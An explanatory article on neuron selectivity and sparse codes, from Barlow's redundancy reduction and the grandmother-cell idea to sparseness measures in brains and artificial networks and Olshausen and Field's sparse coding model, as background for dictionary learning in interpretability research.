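# Neuron selectivity and sparse codes: why selective responses motivate dictionary learning

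## Selective neurons, sparse codes and the argument that links them

Neuron selectivity is the degree to which a neuron responds to only a small share of inputs. Researchers have found highly selective neurons in animal and human brains, and some in artificial neural networks. These neurons attract attention because a person can often describe in a few words what activates them. Many other neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. In recent years, researchers have often studied these using dictionary learning, a family of methods for finding a new, more selective set of units in the activity of the existing neurons. The reasoning behind these methods comes from an older idea that brains use a sparse code, in which only a few units are active at any moment.

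### Units and their responses

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out brief electrical impulses that are all much alike. Its firing rate, the number of impulses per second, varies with its input. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The output is the neuron's activation, a word that can also refer to a biological neuron's firing rate. Artificial neurons are arranged in layers, and the neurons in a layer process the same input in parallel. The word "unit" covers both kinds of neuron and any other element whose response can be recorded.

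An experimenter presents many inputs and records each unit's activation for each one. The inputs might be pictures shown to a monkey while an electrode records impulses, or passages of text given to a language model. The results form a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. A column shows whether a unit responds to few inputs or to most of them (its lifetime sparseness), and a row shows how many units a single input activates (population sparseness). The two can differ. For example, if a hundred units all respond to the same one picture in a hundred, each unit is very selective, but that picture activates all of them.

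### Local, sparse and dense codes

*Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) defines a neural code as the rule that determines which pattern of activity represents which item. Suppose eight units, each either on (1) or off (0), must represent animals. Here are three ways to do it.

| Animal | Local code | Sparse code | Dense code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10000000 | 10001000 | 10110100 |
| Eagle | 01000000 | 01010000 | 11001001 |
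| Otter | 00100000 | 10100000 | 01100110 |
| Penguin | 00010000 | 01100000 | 00011011 |

In the local code, each animal has its own unit. In the sparse code, the first five units stand for fur, feathers, swimming, flying and climbing, the last three are free for other properties, and each animal activates two units. The dense code gives each animal an arbitrary pattern in which four of the eight units are active. Someone who recorded unit 1 would call it the cat unit under the local code and the fur unit under the sparse code. Under the dense code, unit 1 is active for the cat and the eagle. If every pattern with four active units stood for an animal, unit 1 would be active for 35 of the 70 animals, and those 35 would have nothing obvious in common.

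Local codes can represent only a few animals. Eight units can represent eight animals with one unit on for each, 28 with two on, and 70 with four on. Földiák, in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, judges the local capacity too small for any but the most trivial tasks, even with as many units as the primate cortex has. Local codes do allow fast learning, since linking the cat to a response involves only one unit, and they can represent any number of animals at once without confusion. Under the dense code, a cat and an eagle together would turn on seven of the eight units, a pattern nearly useless for identifying them. Sparse codes fall between the two, and in Földiák's comparison they do respectably on every measure, with high capacity, fast learning, good tolerance of damage and the ability to represent several items at once. They also generalise. Learning about penguins carries over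 in part to otters, because both activate the swimming unit. Földiák's favourable comparison assumes a large population of units, however. With only eight, an otter and an eagle together produce the same pattern as a penguin and a bat.

### Barlow, Konorski and the grandmother cell

The case for a sparse code in the brain goes back to the Cambridge physiologist Horace Barlow. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), he asked what the relay stations between the sense organs and the cortex are for. He gave most space to the idea that they recode incoming messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. He also suggested that they might detect "passwords", stimuli with a fixed significance for the animal, such as the small moving object that makes a frog snap.

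The terms come from information theory. Take a pathway of F nerve fibres, each of which either fires or stays silent in each of R time slots per second, and let I be the average number of impulses per second per fibre. With p = I/R, the pathway's capacity, the fastest rate at which it can carry information, is

C = −FR [p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)].

Redundancy is the share of this capacity that the messages leave unused. Capacity peaks when fibres fire in half their time slots, and Barlow assumed that real fibres fire less often. So if the number of fibres and time slots stays fixed, a relay that preserves the information and cuts redundancy has to fire less on average. Barlow called this "economy of impulses". The relay does this by representing common inputs with few impulses and rare inputs with more.

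An example with two input fibres, A and B, shows why this matters for selectivity. Suppose both fire rarely and B almost never fires without A. The most common message is silence, which the code passes on as silence, using no impulses. The rarest is B alone, so it gets the output with the most impulses, one in each of the two output fibres. For the code to lose no information, one output fibre must then fire exactly when A and B differ. Saving impulses has produced a unit that responds to a relation between the inputs and cannot be understood from either input alone. Barlow expected that, in general, an impulse would come to mark a specific, though not necessarily simple, feature of the input.

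The cortex has far more cells than the incoming pathway has fibres, and spreading the same information over more cells further lowers the total number of impulses. Barlow therefore wondered whether, at the highest level, only a few cells are active at any instant, or even one. A skilled writer can evoke a complex scene at about four words a second from a vocabulary of about ten thousand. Barlow speculated, "for entertainment only", that a brain with a million cells might do as well if some cell fired every tenth of a second and each cell fired about once a day.

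The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski gave single cells a larger role. As Gross recounts in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002), Konorski proposed in 1967 that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, each responsible for a whole percept such as a face or a hand. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more elaborate patterns, and Konorski extended this progression to whole percepts. He also drew on patients who had lost the ability to recognise particular kinds of thing after brain damage. Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin, who did not know of Konorski's proposal, told his students at MIT a tall tale about a neurosurgeon who finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother. The surgeon destroys these cells in a patient, who can no longer conceive of his own mother, and then moves on to grandmother cells.

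The name came to mean any hypothetical neuron that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus. Even in the tale, thousands of such cells respond to one mother, so the idea never required a single cell to represent the whole concept. In terms of the eight units, it is a local code with spare copies. Current writing sometimes confuses this with a sparse code. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of how interpretable the units found by dictionary learning in vision models are, describes the neuroscience debate between sparse and distributed coding in a background passage and gives "grandmother cell" as the colloquial name for the sparse side. But a grandmother cell represents only one item, while a unit in a sparse code, like the fur unit, helps represent many.

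Barlow took the intermediate position in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), which set out five "dogmas". One is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with the fewest active neurons. In his view, perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word stands for. A high firing rate means high certainty that the neuron's "trigger feature" is present. Interpretability researchers now hope to find something close to this in language models.

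In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow withdrew part of the 1961 proposal. Barlow pointed out that the two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres and the first visual area of the cortex about a billion neurons, so the cortex is hardly compressing its input into fewer neurons. Compression would also make learning harder, because an animal that needs to know how often something happens has to count it, and a dense code generally has no unit that is active for that thing alone. In a simple model, reliably counting R different inputs took about R units, although log₂ R units are enough to tell the inputs apart (for eight inputs, eight units rather than three). Barlow still favoured keeping few neurons active at once, but concluded that economizing on the total number of neurons is a bad idea.

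### Features as directions

A layer's activations for one input are a list of numbers, or vector, that gives a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. Each neuron's activation is the point's position along one axis. A feature, a property of the input that the network represents, need not line up with any axis. Suppose that in a layer of two neurons, fur adds 3 to the first and 1 to the second, and feathers add 1 to the first and 3 to the second. Fur is then the direction (3, 1) in the space. Both neurons respond to both features, so neither identifies fur on its own. But three times the first activation minus the second is 8 for fur and 0 for feathers, so a weighted sum of the neurons can distinguish fur from feathers.

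Some evidence suggests that real networks work this way. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, ran pictures through a vision network and found that the activations for an elephant plus the activations for a pink ball came close to the activations for a picture of both. Ten further examples gave the same result against a baseline, but adding the raw pixels did not. This was a small test on simple scenes, and it does not show that every feature is a direction.

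### The argument in five steps

The path from selective neurons to dictionary learning runs as follows.

1. A unit that responds to few things is easy to name.
2. Brains seem to contain such units, and an objective that rewards sparse activity produces them in computer models.
3. Some artificial neurons are like this, but many seem to respond to mixtures.
4. If the features are sparse even though the neurons are mixed, a better set of directions may be recoverable from the activations.
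5. Dictionary learning looks for those directions.

Selective units are often easy to name, and researchers can measure how easy. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that keeps only the strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. For each of 100 random neurons, a second language model read the passages that activated the neuron most and wrote a description. Using only that description, it then had to sort 20 new passages into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time, a 43 per cent improvement on an ordinary model of matching quality, which implies about 61 per cent for the ordinary model. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The neurons included one for planning verbs, one for loud sounds and one for the moral at the end of a story. But a unit can be very selective and still have no good description, for example if it responds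 only to three rare and unrelated things.

Recordings repeatedly find neurons that seem to respond to only a narrow range of inputs, though no experimenter can present every possible input to confirm this. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why such neurons exist, even though devoting a neuron to one concept is usually assumed to be inefficient and fragile. It assumes that stimuli arise from distinct causes, that few of these causes are present at a time, and that neural activity cannot be negative. Under these assumptions, the best possible code has individual neurons that each follow one cause if there are enough neurons, and is distributed if there are too few.

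Researchers have also observed that artificial neurons often respond to mixtures of concepts, which simple geometry makes unsurprising. A layer with n neurons can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so, as *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out, a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept its own perpendicular direction. Researchers call the resulting overlap superposition. Some neurons that seem to respond to mixtures may instead respond to a single concept that nobody has named.

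The fourth step is the hypothesis that few features are present at once, and the argument depends on it. If a third feature, swimming, adds 1 to each of the two neurons, their activations alone cannot determine the strengths of all three features. Activations of (4, 4) could mean fur and feathers together, or swimming at four times the strength. The explanation with the fewest active features is swimming, which is correct because no animal has both fur and feathers. If each input contained only one of the three features, thousands of recorded points would fall on three lines through the origin, and anyone could find the three directions without knowing what they stood for. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, gives the conditions under which this kind of recovery works for large numbers of features. Klindt and colleagues rely on it, and on the assumptions that the network represents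 features linearly and that few are present at once.

Selective neurons support this hypothesis only indirectly. A neuron that responds to something rare and nameable shows that the network represents at least one such thing. It does not show that the things mixed neurons represent are also rare and nameable, and the neurons people cite as examples are necessarily ones that mixing did not obscure.

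Dictionary learning is a method, so it can work well or badly but can't be true or false. Its usual form today is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units of its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach directly to decades of work on sparse coding. The method returns a set of directions whether or not the network has sparse features, so getting directions back is no evidence that the network has them.

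Researchers can also stop after the third step and improve how they read neurons. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists three reasons the field moved on from neurons: one neuron can mix several meanings, lists of neurons came without a stated threshold, and findings did not carry over from one study to the next. Sparse autoencoders and related methods address these problems by training a second model and reading its features instead. Reading neurons directly requires no second model. It identifies the model's own neurons, which researchers can remove to see what they do, and others can repeat the reading on new inputs or on another model of the same design. *Calibrated concept profiles* takes no position on whether neurons or learned features are the better unit, but two of the three problems it lists concern how people measured neurons.

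## How selectivity and sparseness are measured

Before calling a neuron selective, a researcher has to decide how uneven its responses must be and over which inputs. Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers use different formulas, and the same neuron can score near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

### One formula for units and for populations

The usual measure in neuroscience comes from Edmund Rolls and Alessandro Treves. Take n responses r, none of them negative, and divide the square of their mean by the mean of their squares:

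a = (Σr/n)² / (Σr²/n)

In 2000 William Vinje and Jack Gallant turned the scale round, so that higher values mean sparser responses, and stretched it to run from 0 to 1:

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

Squaring gives large responses extra weight, so when the same total is concentrated in fewer responses, the mean of the squares rises, a falls and S rises. Here are three sets of four responses, each adding up to 8.

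| Responses | Square of the mean | Mean of the squares | a | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

When a unit responds equally to k of the n inputs and not at all to the others, a is k/n, the share of inputs that activate it. Graded responses give intermediate values; for example, responses spread evenly from zero to the maximum give a = 0.75.

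Both versions remain in use, so a score of 0.2 can mean a sparse response in one paper and a dense one in another. Rolls and Treves (2011), in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, report a, where low means sparse. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* uses S, where high means sparse, for neurons that respond to odours, and *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* uses it for the units of a model network. S also barely separates highly selective units. With 1,000 inputs, a unit that responds to ten of them has an S of 0.991 and a unit that responds to one has an S of 1, but their values of a differ tenfold.

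A constant background rate lowers S. Adding a background rate of 2 to the responses 8, 0, 0, 0 makes them 10, 2, 2, 2 and lowers S from 1 to 0.57. Rolls and Treves describe a face-responsive neuron in a monkey that fired about 20 impulses a second with no stimulus. Over 68 pictures, its a was 0.69, or 0.19 after they subtracted the background rate. The corresponding values of S are 0.31 and 0.82.

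The same formula gives lifetime sparseness for a column of the response table and population sparseness for a row.

### Selective units in a dense code, and the reverse

Selective units form a dense code if they all respond to the same input. For example, four units that fire only for stimulus 1 are each selective, but all four are active when that stimulus is shown.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Population sparseness |
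|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stimulus 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Stimulus 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Stimulus 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Lifetime sparseness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

A row of zeros has no score because the formula divides zero by zero. In another case, unit 1 fires for every input and the other units stay silent.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Population sparseness |
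|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stimulus 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stimulus 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stimulus 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lifetime sparseness | 0 | none | none | none | |

If only one unit in a population is active, and it responds equally to every stimulus, the population is as sparse as it can be, but the unit is completely unselective and the code does not distinguish the stimuli.

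Ben Willmore and David Tolhurst showed in *Characterizing the sparseness of neural codes* (2001) that this happens in realistic codes too. They measured lifetime sparseness by kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few extreme values account for most of the variation. With m for the mean response,

K = [Σ(r − m)⁴/n] / [Σ(r − m)²/n]² − 3

K is 0 for a bell curve and, unlike S, has no upper limit. It is about 95 for a unit that responds to one input in 100 and about 995 for a unit that responds to one in 1,000.

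Willmore and Tolhurst compared several coding schemes modelled on biology. Three measures of population sparseness agreed closely with one another, but lifetime kurtosis did not correlate with them. Striped local filters, which resemble the preferred stimuli of cells in the first visual area of the cortex, had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness, although researchers had often assumed that both would be high. Principal components, which are directions ordered by how much of the variation in the data each one captures, gave the highest population sparseness. A few of them capture most of the variation in a set of images, so the code relies on the same few units across images.

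Selective units can also be redundant. Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, simulated 256 neurons that learned independently from patches of photographs. Each neuron responded sparsely, but many came to prefer nearly the same stripes, so the population covered only part of what the images contained. Because the two kinds of sparseness were not enough to describe such a population, Willmore and colleagues also measured dispersal, the sum of the standard deviations of all the neurons' responses after dividing each by the largest. Dispersal is 256 if all the neurons vary equally and close to 1 if nearly all the variation comes from one neuron. Redundant neurons also give high dispersal, so they separately measured how much the neurons' preferred patterns overlapped.

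Földiák points out that, for units that are either on or off, the share of units that are active, averaged over stimuli, must equal the share of stimuli that activate a unit, averaged over units. Both are the number of active entries in the table divided by the total number of entries. This average is a quarter in both tables above and in a local code where each of the four units has its own stimulus, so it cannot distinguish the three codes.

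Agreement requires stronger conditions when responses are graded and scored with S. If all units have the same response distribution and respond independently, rows and columns are samples from one distribution, so their average scores match apart from sampling error. The four units that fire only for stimulus 1 have the same distribution but are not independent, and the unit that fires for every stimulus has a different distribution from the silent units.

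### The dispute over inferior temporal cortex

Two groups have disagreed about whether average single-neuron sparseness matches average population sparseness in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area late in the visual pathway where neurons respond to objects and faces. In *Neuronal selectivity, population sparseness, and ergodicity in the inferior temporal visual cortex*, Franco, Rolls and colleagues (2007) showed macaques 20 pictures and found that the average a was 0.77 for both single neurons and the population. They called the code "weakly ergodic" and concluded that the neurons' preferences must be uncorrelated. In physics, a system is ergodic if one component's average over time equals the average over all components at one moment.

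Matching averages alone do not establish that. If units 1 and 2 both respond 4, 4, 0, 0 to four stimuli, and units 3 and 4 both respond 0, 0, 4, 4, every unit and every stimulus scores 0.67 even though the units come in identical pairs. But Franco's team had direct evidence. Rolls and Treves report that the mean correlation over 406 pairs of neurons was only 0.05.

Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, recorded 674 neurons in two macaques viewing 806 photographs and found that population responses were sparser than single-neuron responses. Median kurtosis was 9.61 for the population and 1.88 for single neurons, and three other measures also showed the population to be sparser. They attributed the earlier result to its small sample, and the gap shrank when they drew smaller samples from their own data.

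Part of the disagreement disappears when the results are put on the same scale. The 0.77 reported by Franco and colleagues corresponds to an S of about 0.24. Franco and colleagues scaled every neuron to the same mean firing rate before computing population sparseness, so that a few very active cells could not make the population look sparse. With that scaling, Lehky and colleagues' median S was 0.29 for single neurons and 0.36 for the population. Without it, the population figure was 0.56. Kurtosis still differs widely after scaling, at 1.88 for single neurons and 7.98 for the population.

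Lehky and colleagues traced the gap to differences in dynamic range, meaning how much a neuron's firing varies from picture to picture. Removing the 10% of neurons with the largest range cut population sparseness sharply, while removing the most selective 10% hardly changed it. When they divided each neuron's responses by their standard deviation, the population was less sparse than the single neurons. So whether the population is sparser depends on whether neurons with a wide range should count for more. The larger sample supports Lehky and colleagues' result for unscaled firing rates, but the population is not sparser on every reasonable measure.

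In *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, Dong, Liu and Hu (2017) simulated 10,000 neurons, each responding to at most 100 or 200 of 2,000 stimuli. In most cases the population was sparser than the single neurons. This supports the larger study only up to a point, because the simulations assumed what Lehky and colleagues had inferred, that each neuron has simple preferences and that there are a great many different preferences overall. The results show that this account fits the recordings, but other accounts might fit too. The kurtosis estimates also varied widely in some of the simulations, which is a reason not to rely on kurtosis alone.

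### Measures for artificial networks

Image-recognition networks learn from pictures with class labels, so researchers often ask how selective a unit is for a class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience. For each class, they averaged the unit's activation over the pictures in that class. With μ for the highest of these averages and μ′ for the unit's mean activation over the other classes,

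class selectivity index = (μ − μ′) / (μ + μ′)

A unit with the same average activity for every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1 (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020, *Selectivity considered harmful*). Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) call the same quantity class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*.

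CCMAS compares average activations, so it does not show how many pictures in the class activate the unit. Suppose there are 1,000 classes of 100 pictures each, and a unit outputs 10 for ten of the goldfish pictures, 10 for 500 of the 99,900 other pictures, and 0 for everything else. Its mean is 1 for goldfish and 0.05 for the rest, so its CCMAS is 0.90. Yet it misses 90 per cent of the goldfish pictures, and 98 per cent of the pictures that activate it show something else. A unit that responded to one goldfish picture and nothing else would get the maximum score of 1.

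CCMAS is also high for units that respond to several classes. A unit that responds equally to ten of the 1,000 classes scores 0.98, although its response does not distinguish between those ten. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class scores low. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which also identifies units informative about many classes, and found similar results.

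Precision is the share of pictures above some activation threshold that belong to a given class. One version uses the 60 pictures that activate a unit most. Researchers who used it called a unit an object detector if more than 75 per cent of those pictures showed the same thing. Recall, or hit rate, is the share of the class above the threshold. A high threshold can give excellent precision but very poor recall. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines a "class selectivity index" from the labels of a neuron's top pictures, weighted by activation. It has the same name as the index of Morcos and colleagues, but like precision, it leaves out every picture below the top group.

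Gale and colleagues compared these measures on AlexNet, an early image network. One unit had a CCMAS of 0.92. Its precision was 0.98, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarch images in the set, and 72 monarch images did not activate the unit at all.

A lower threshold brings in more monarchs, but also many more pictures of other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is recall plus the share of other pictures that fall below the threshold, minus 1. The highest informedness was 0.82, but more than 99 per cent of the pictures above that threshold were not monarchs. Monarchs made up fewer than two in every thousand pictures, so even a low false-alarm rate produced more false alarms than hits. The unit's response is therefore useful evidence of a monarch,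 but the unit is a poor monarch detector. Both precision and recall are needed to show this, at a stated threshold and ideally at several.

Many artificial units output exactly zero much of the time, so researchers can also measure sparseness by counting nonzero outputs. A unit's activation density is the share of inputs for which its output is not zero. The monarch unit was zero for about 597,000 of some 720,000 pictures, a density of about 17 per cent. L0 is the number of units active for an input (a row of the table), averaged over inputs. L0 equals the sum of the units' densities, so Földiák's argument about on/off units applies here exactly. A sparse autoencoder with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80 has an average density of 0.5 per cent.

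Dictionaries with the same L0, the average number of active latents per input, can contain very different latents. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents with an L0 of 80, each latent might be active for 0.5 per cent of inputs. Alternatively, 40 might be active for every input, with an average of 40 of the other 15,960 also active each time. Counting active responses also ignores their size. A unit with responses of 8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a density of 100 per cent, while its S is 0.97.

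### Which inputs, and which units

Each of these scores depends on the set of inputs used to measure it. Rolls and Treves report that, after subtracting the background rate, the average a for face-responsive neurons was 0.33 over a set of faces and other pictures, but 0.60 over the faces alone. The same neurons therefore look selective among pictures in general but broadly responsive among faces. When Lehky and colleagues added 100 responses, drawn from the most effective quarter of the pictures, to each neuron's original 806, mean single-neuron kurtosis fell from 3.50 to 2.47. Kurtosis also rose with the number of pictures, because a small set is likely to miss the rare picture that excites a neuron strongly.

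Recordings that miss silent units can also underestimate population sparseness. If four recorded units respond 4, 4, 0, 0 to a stimulus, population sparseness is 0.67. Including four silent cells that the electrode passed without detecting would raise it to 0.86. Average lifetime sparseness would not change, because a unit that never responds has no score. Franco and colleagues analysed only neurons whose responses differed significantly between stimuli. Lehky and colleagues kept every cell they could isolate, but their method would have missed cells that were silent both at rest and for the pictures shown as the electrode advanced. They expected few of these, since the distribution of their selectivity scores had a single peak with no upturn at the selective end. Földiák points out that experimenters who cannot find what a cell prefers usually move on to the next one, so the most selective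 cells tend to drop out of the data.

Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, recorded from awake rats with a glass electrode that attaches to a cell whether or not it is firing. Half of the neurons responded to none of the sounds. Fewer than 5 per cent fired strongly at any instant, and leaving out the unresponsive half would have roughly doubled that share. The population response to these sounds was sparse, but this does not show that each neuron was narrowly tuned.

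The recording method also affects the score. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, compared electrode recordings with calcium imaging, which detects a glow that follows a neuron's impulses, in the visual cortex of mice shown the same stimuli. Imaging gave higher lifetime sparseness and a smaller share of responsive neurons. It makes responses look sparser because a burst of impulses produces a disproportionately bright glow, while isolated impulses often leave no detectable trace. Electrodes favour very active cells and can merge the impulses of several quiet ones.

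Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network without error, but the results still depend on the inputs they choose. Gale and colleagues used only the pictures that AlexNet had classified correctly, about 720,000 of 1.3 million, so their hit rates exclude the rest. A unit that responds to one input in a million has about a 90 per cent chance of not responding to any of 100,000 sampled inputs, and would then look the same as a unit that never responds. In a sparse autoencoder, latents that never activate leave L0 unchanged but lower the average density. If half of the 16,000 latents are dead, the average density is 0.5 per cent over all of them and 1 per cent over the live ones.

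## How a penalty on activity produces selective units

Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) showed that selective units can arise from an objective with no term for selectivity. Their algorithm learned a set of patterns that it could combine to rebuild small patches of unlabeled photographs while keeping activity low. The learned patterns resembled the preferred stimuli of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

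Those neurons, called simple cells, respond roughly as a weighted sum of the light in a small part of the visual field. The weights make up the cell's receptive field and usually form a few parallel stripes, alternately positive and negative. Physiologists describe such fields as localized (confined to a small region), oriented (the stripes run in one direction) and band-pass (the cell responds best to stripes of a limited range of widths).

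Several groups had already tried to derive these fields from the statistics of natural images with principal components analysis. In the companion paper *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) calculated the components for patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The components spread across the whole patch, and the vast majority did not resemble any known receptive field. Scrambled images with the same coarse statistics but no edges gave components that looked identical, so the components could not have depended on edges.

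### The cost of a code

The sparse coding model treats a patch as a weighted sum of patterns:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + noise

Here x is the list of pixel values, each dᵢ is a pattern of the same size (an atom of the dictionary), and aᵢ is the activation of unit i, which may be positive or negative. A patch can have many codes, and the model selects the one with the lowest cost:

E = |x − Σ aᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

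The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over the pixels. The second penalizes activity, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and σ sets the scale on which an activation counts as large. Olshausen and Field tried |a|, log(1 + a²) and −exp(−a²) for the function S, with similar results. All three penalize one large activation less than several moderate ones with the same sum of squares. For example, the squares of (1, 0) and of (0.71, 0.71) both sum to 1, but under |a| the penalty is 1 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second.

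We can also read the penalty as an assumption about the causes of images. If the noise is Gaussian, the code that minimizes the objective is the most probable one, given a prior belief about how active each unit tends to be. The penalty |a| corresponds to an exponential prior, and log(1 + a²) to a Cauchy prior. Both priors have a peak at zero and long tails, so a unit is usually near zero and occasionally far from it.

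### Three atoms in a plane

An example with two pixels and three atoms shows what the penalty does. The atoms have length 1 and point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, so d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, 0.87). If the input is exactly d₂, one code for it uses d₂ alone, and another uses d₁ and d₃, since d₁ + d₃ = d₂. Mixtures of the two codes also work, and every exact code has the form (t, 1 − t, t) for some number t.

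| Activations of units 1, 2, 3 | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Minimizing a penalty on absolute values selects the first row, with one active unit, while minimizing a penalty on squares selects the last, with all three active. Whether a penalty on activity produces a sparse code therefore depends on its form.

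A plain linear filter instead uses an atom as its weights, multiplying the atom and the input pixel by pixel and adding up the products. For this input the three filters give 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Units 1 and 3 respond because their atoms overlap with the input, although neither is needed to describe it. Rebuilding the input from these three numbers would give 1.5 times d₂, which is larger than the input.

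Inference, the search for the best code, removes the excess. Olshausen and Field adjusted each activation step by step at the rate

bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

until it stopped changing. The first term, bᵢ, is the filter's response to the input. In the second, Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between atoms i and j, so each active unit subtracts from the others in proportion to how similar their atoms are. The last term, in which S′ is the slope of the penalty, pushes the activation towards zero. In the example, unit 1 starts with a drive of 0.5. Once unit 2 has reached 1, the overlap of 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from that drive and leaves nothing, and the same happens to unit 3. The penalty then keeps both units at zero.

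This competition makes a unit more selective than its own filter. The filter for d₂ responds positively to input directions from −30 to 150 degrees, which is half of the circle. With the absolute-value penalty and exact reconstruction, unit 2 has a positive activation only from 0 to 120 degrees. An input at 0 degrees, for example, gives a filter response of 0.5 but an activation of zero, because d₁ accounts for that input completely.

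The smoother penalties usually leave small activations instead of exact zeros. The function log(1 + a²) is flat at zero, so it barely penalizes very small activations. With σ = 1, the exact code with the lowest penalty in the example is about (0.25, 0.75, 0.25). With σ = 0.1, it is about (0.005, 0.995, 0.005), so the two neighbouring units are nearly silent but not exactly zero.

### Learning the atoms

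In the example the atoms were given, but the algorithm has to learn them. It starts with random atoms and alternates between two steps. For each patch it finds the best activations with the atoms held fixed. After a batch of patches, it changes each atom by

Δdᵢ = η × average of aᵢ(x − x̂)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and η is a small step size. An atom therefore moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed on the patches where its unit was active. Suppose that the middle atom in the example had started at 50 degrees, that the inputs lie at 60 degrees, and that only this unit is active. The reconstruction then falls short on the side towards 60 degrees, and an update with η = 0.1 turns the atom by about one degree in that direction.

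If atoms could grow without limit, tiny activations could reconstruct every patch and the penalty would shrink to almost nothing. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting the length of each atom so that every unit's activations kept the same variance.

That adjustment also connects the penalty to lifetime sparseness. The algorithm applies the penalty to one patch at a time, which rewards population sparseness, but the total over the training set also includes each unit's responses across all patches. With the mean square held fixed, the penalty is lowest for a unit that responds strongly and rarely. For example, a unit that responds 4, 0, 0, 0 to four patches and one that responds 2, 2, 2, 2 both have a mean square of 4, but under |a| the first has a total penalty of 4 and the second has 8.

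### What the algorithm learned from photographs

Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels, as training data. They first filtered the photographs to strengthen fine detail, because coarse variations of light and dark would otherwise have dominated the squared error, and to remove the finest detail, which contains artefacts of the pixel grid. They then cut out 16 by 16 pixel patches and trained 192 atoms, using log(1 + a²) as the penalty. The atoms settled after about 4,000 updates, or some 400,000 patches.

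All but a few coarse atoms covered only part of the patch. They were oriented, and each was selective for a limited range of stripe widths. Together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. Reconstructions missed about 10 per cent of the images' variance. A smaller run, with 144 atoms and patches of 12 by 12 pixels, gave similar results.

Olshausen and Field compared their atoms with V1 simple cells by appearance and by two averages. The atoms had a mean bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and a mean length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 2. Olshausen and Field called these values reasonably similar, but the model's fields were noticeably stubbier than real ones. Two averages also cannot show whether the model reproduces the variety of shapes found in the cortex.

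Olshausen and Field also mapped the receptive fields as a physiologist would, by presenting single spots at every position and recording each unit's activation after inference. The mapped fields looked much like the atoms but were somewhat more restricted. They attributed the difference to the sparseness term, which they expected to make each unit more "choosy". The three-atom example shows the same narrowing. They developed the point in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), which considers codes with more atoms than the input has effective dimensions. Since such atoms overlap, only those needed to represent the image are active after inference, and a unit's response is no longer a purely linear function of the image. This could explain why simple cells also depart weakly from linearity.

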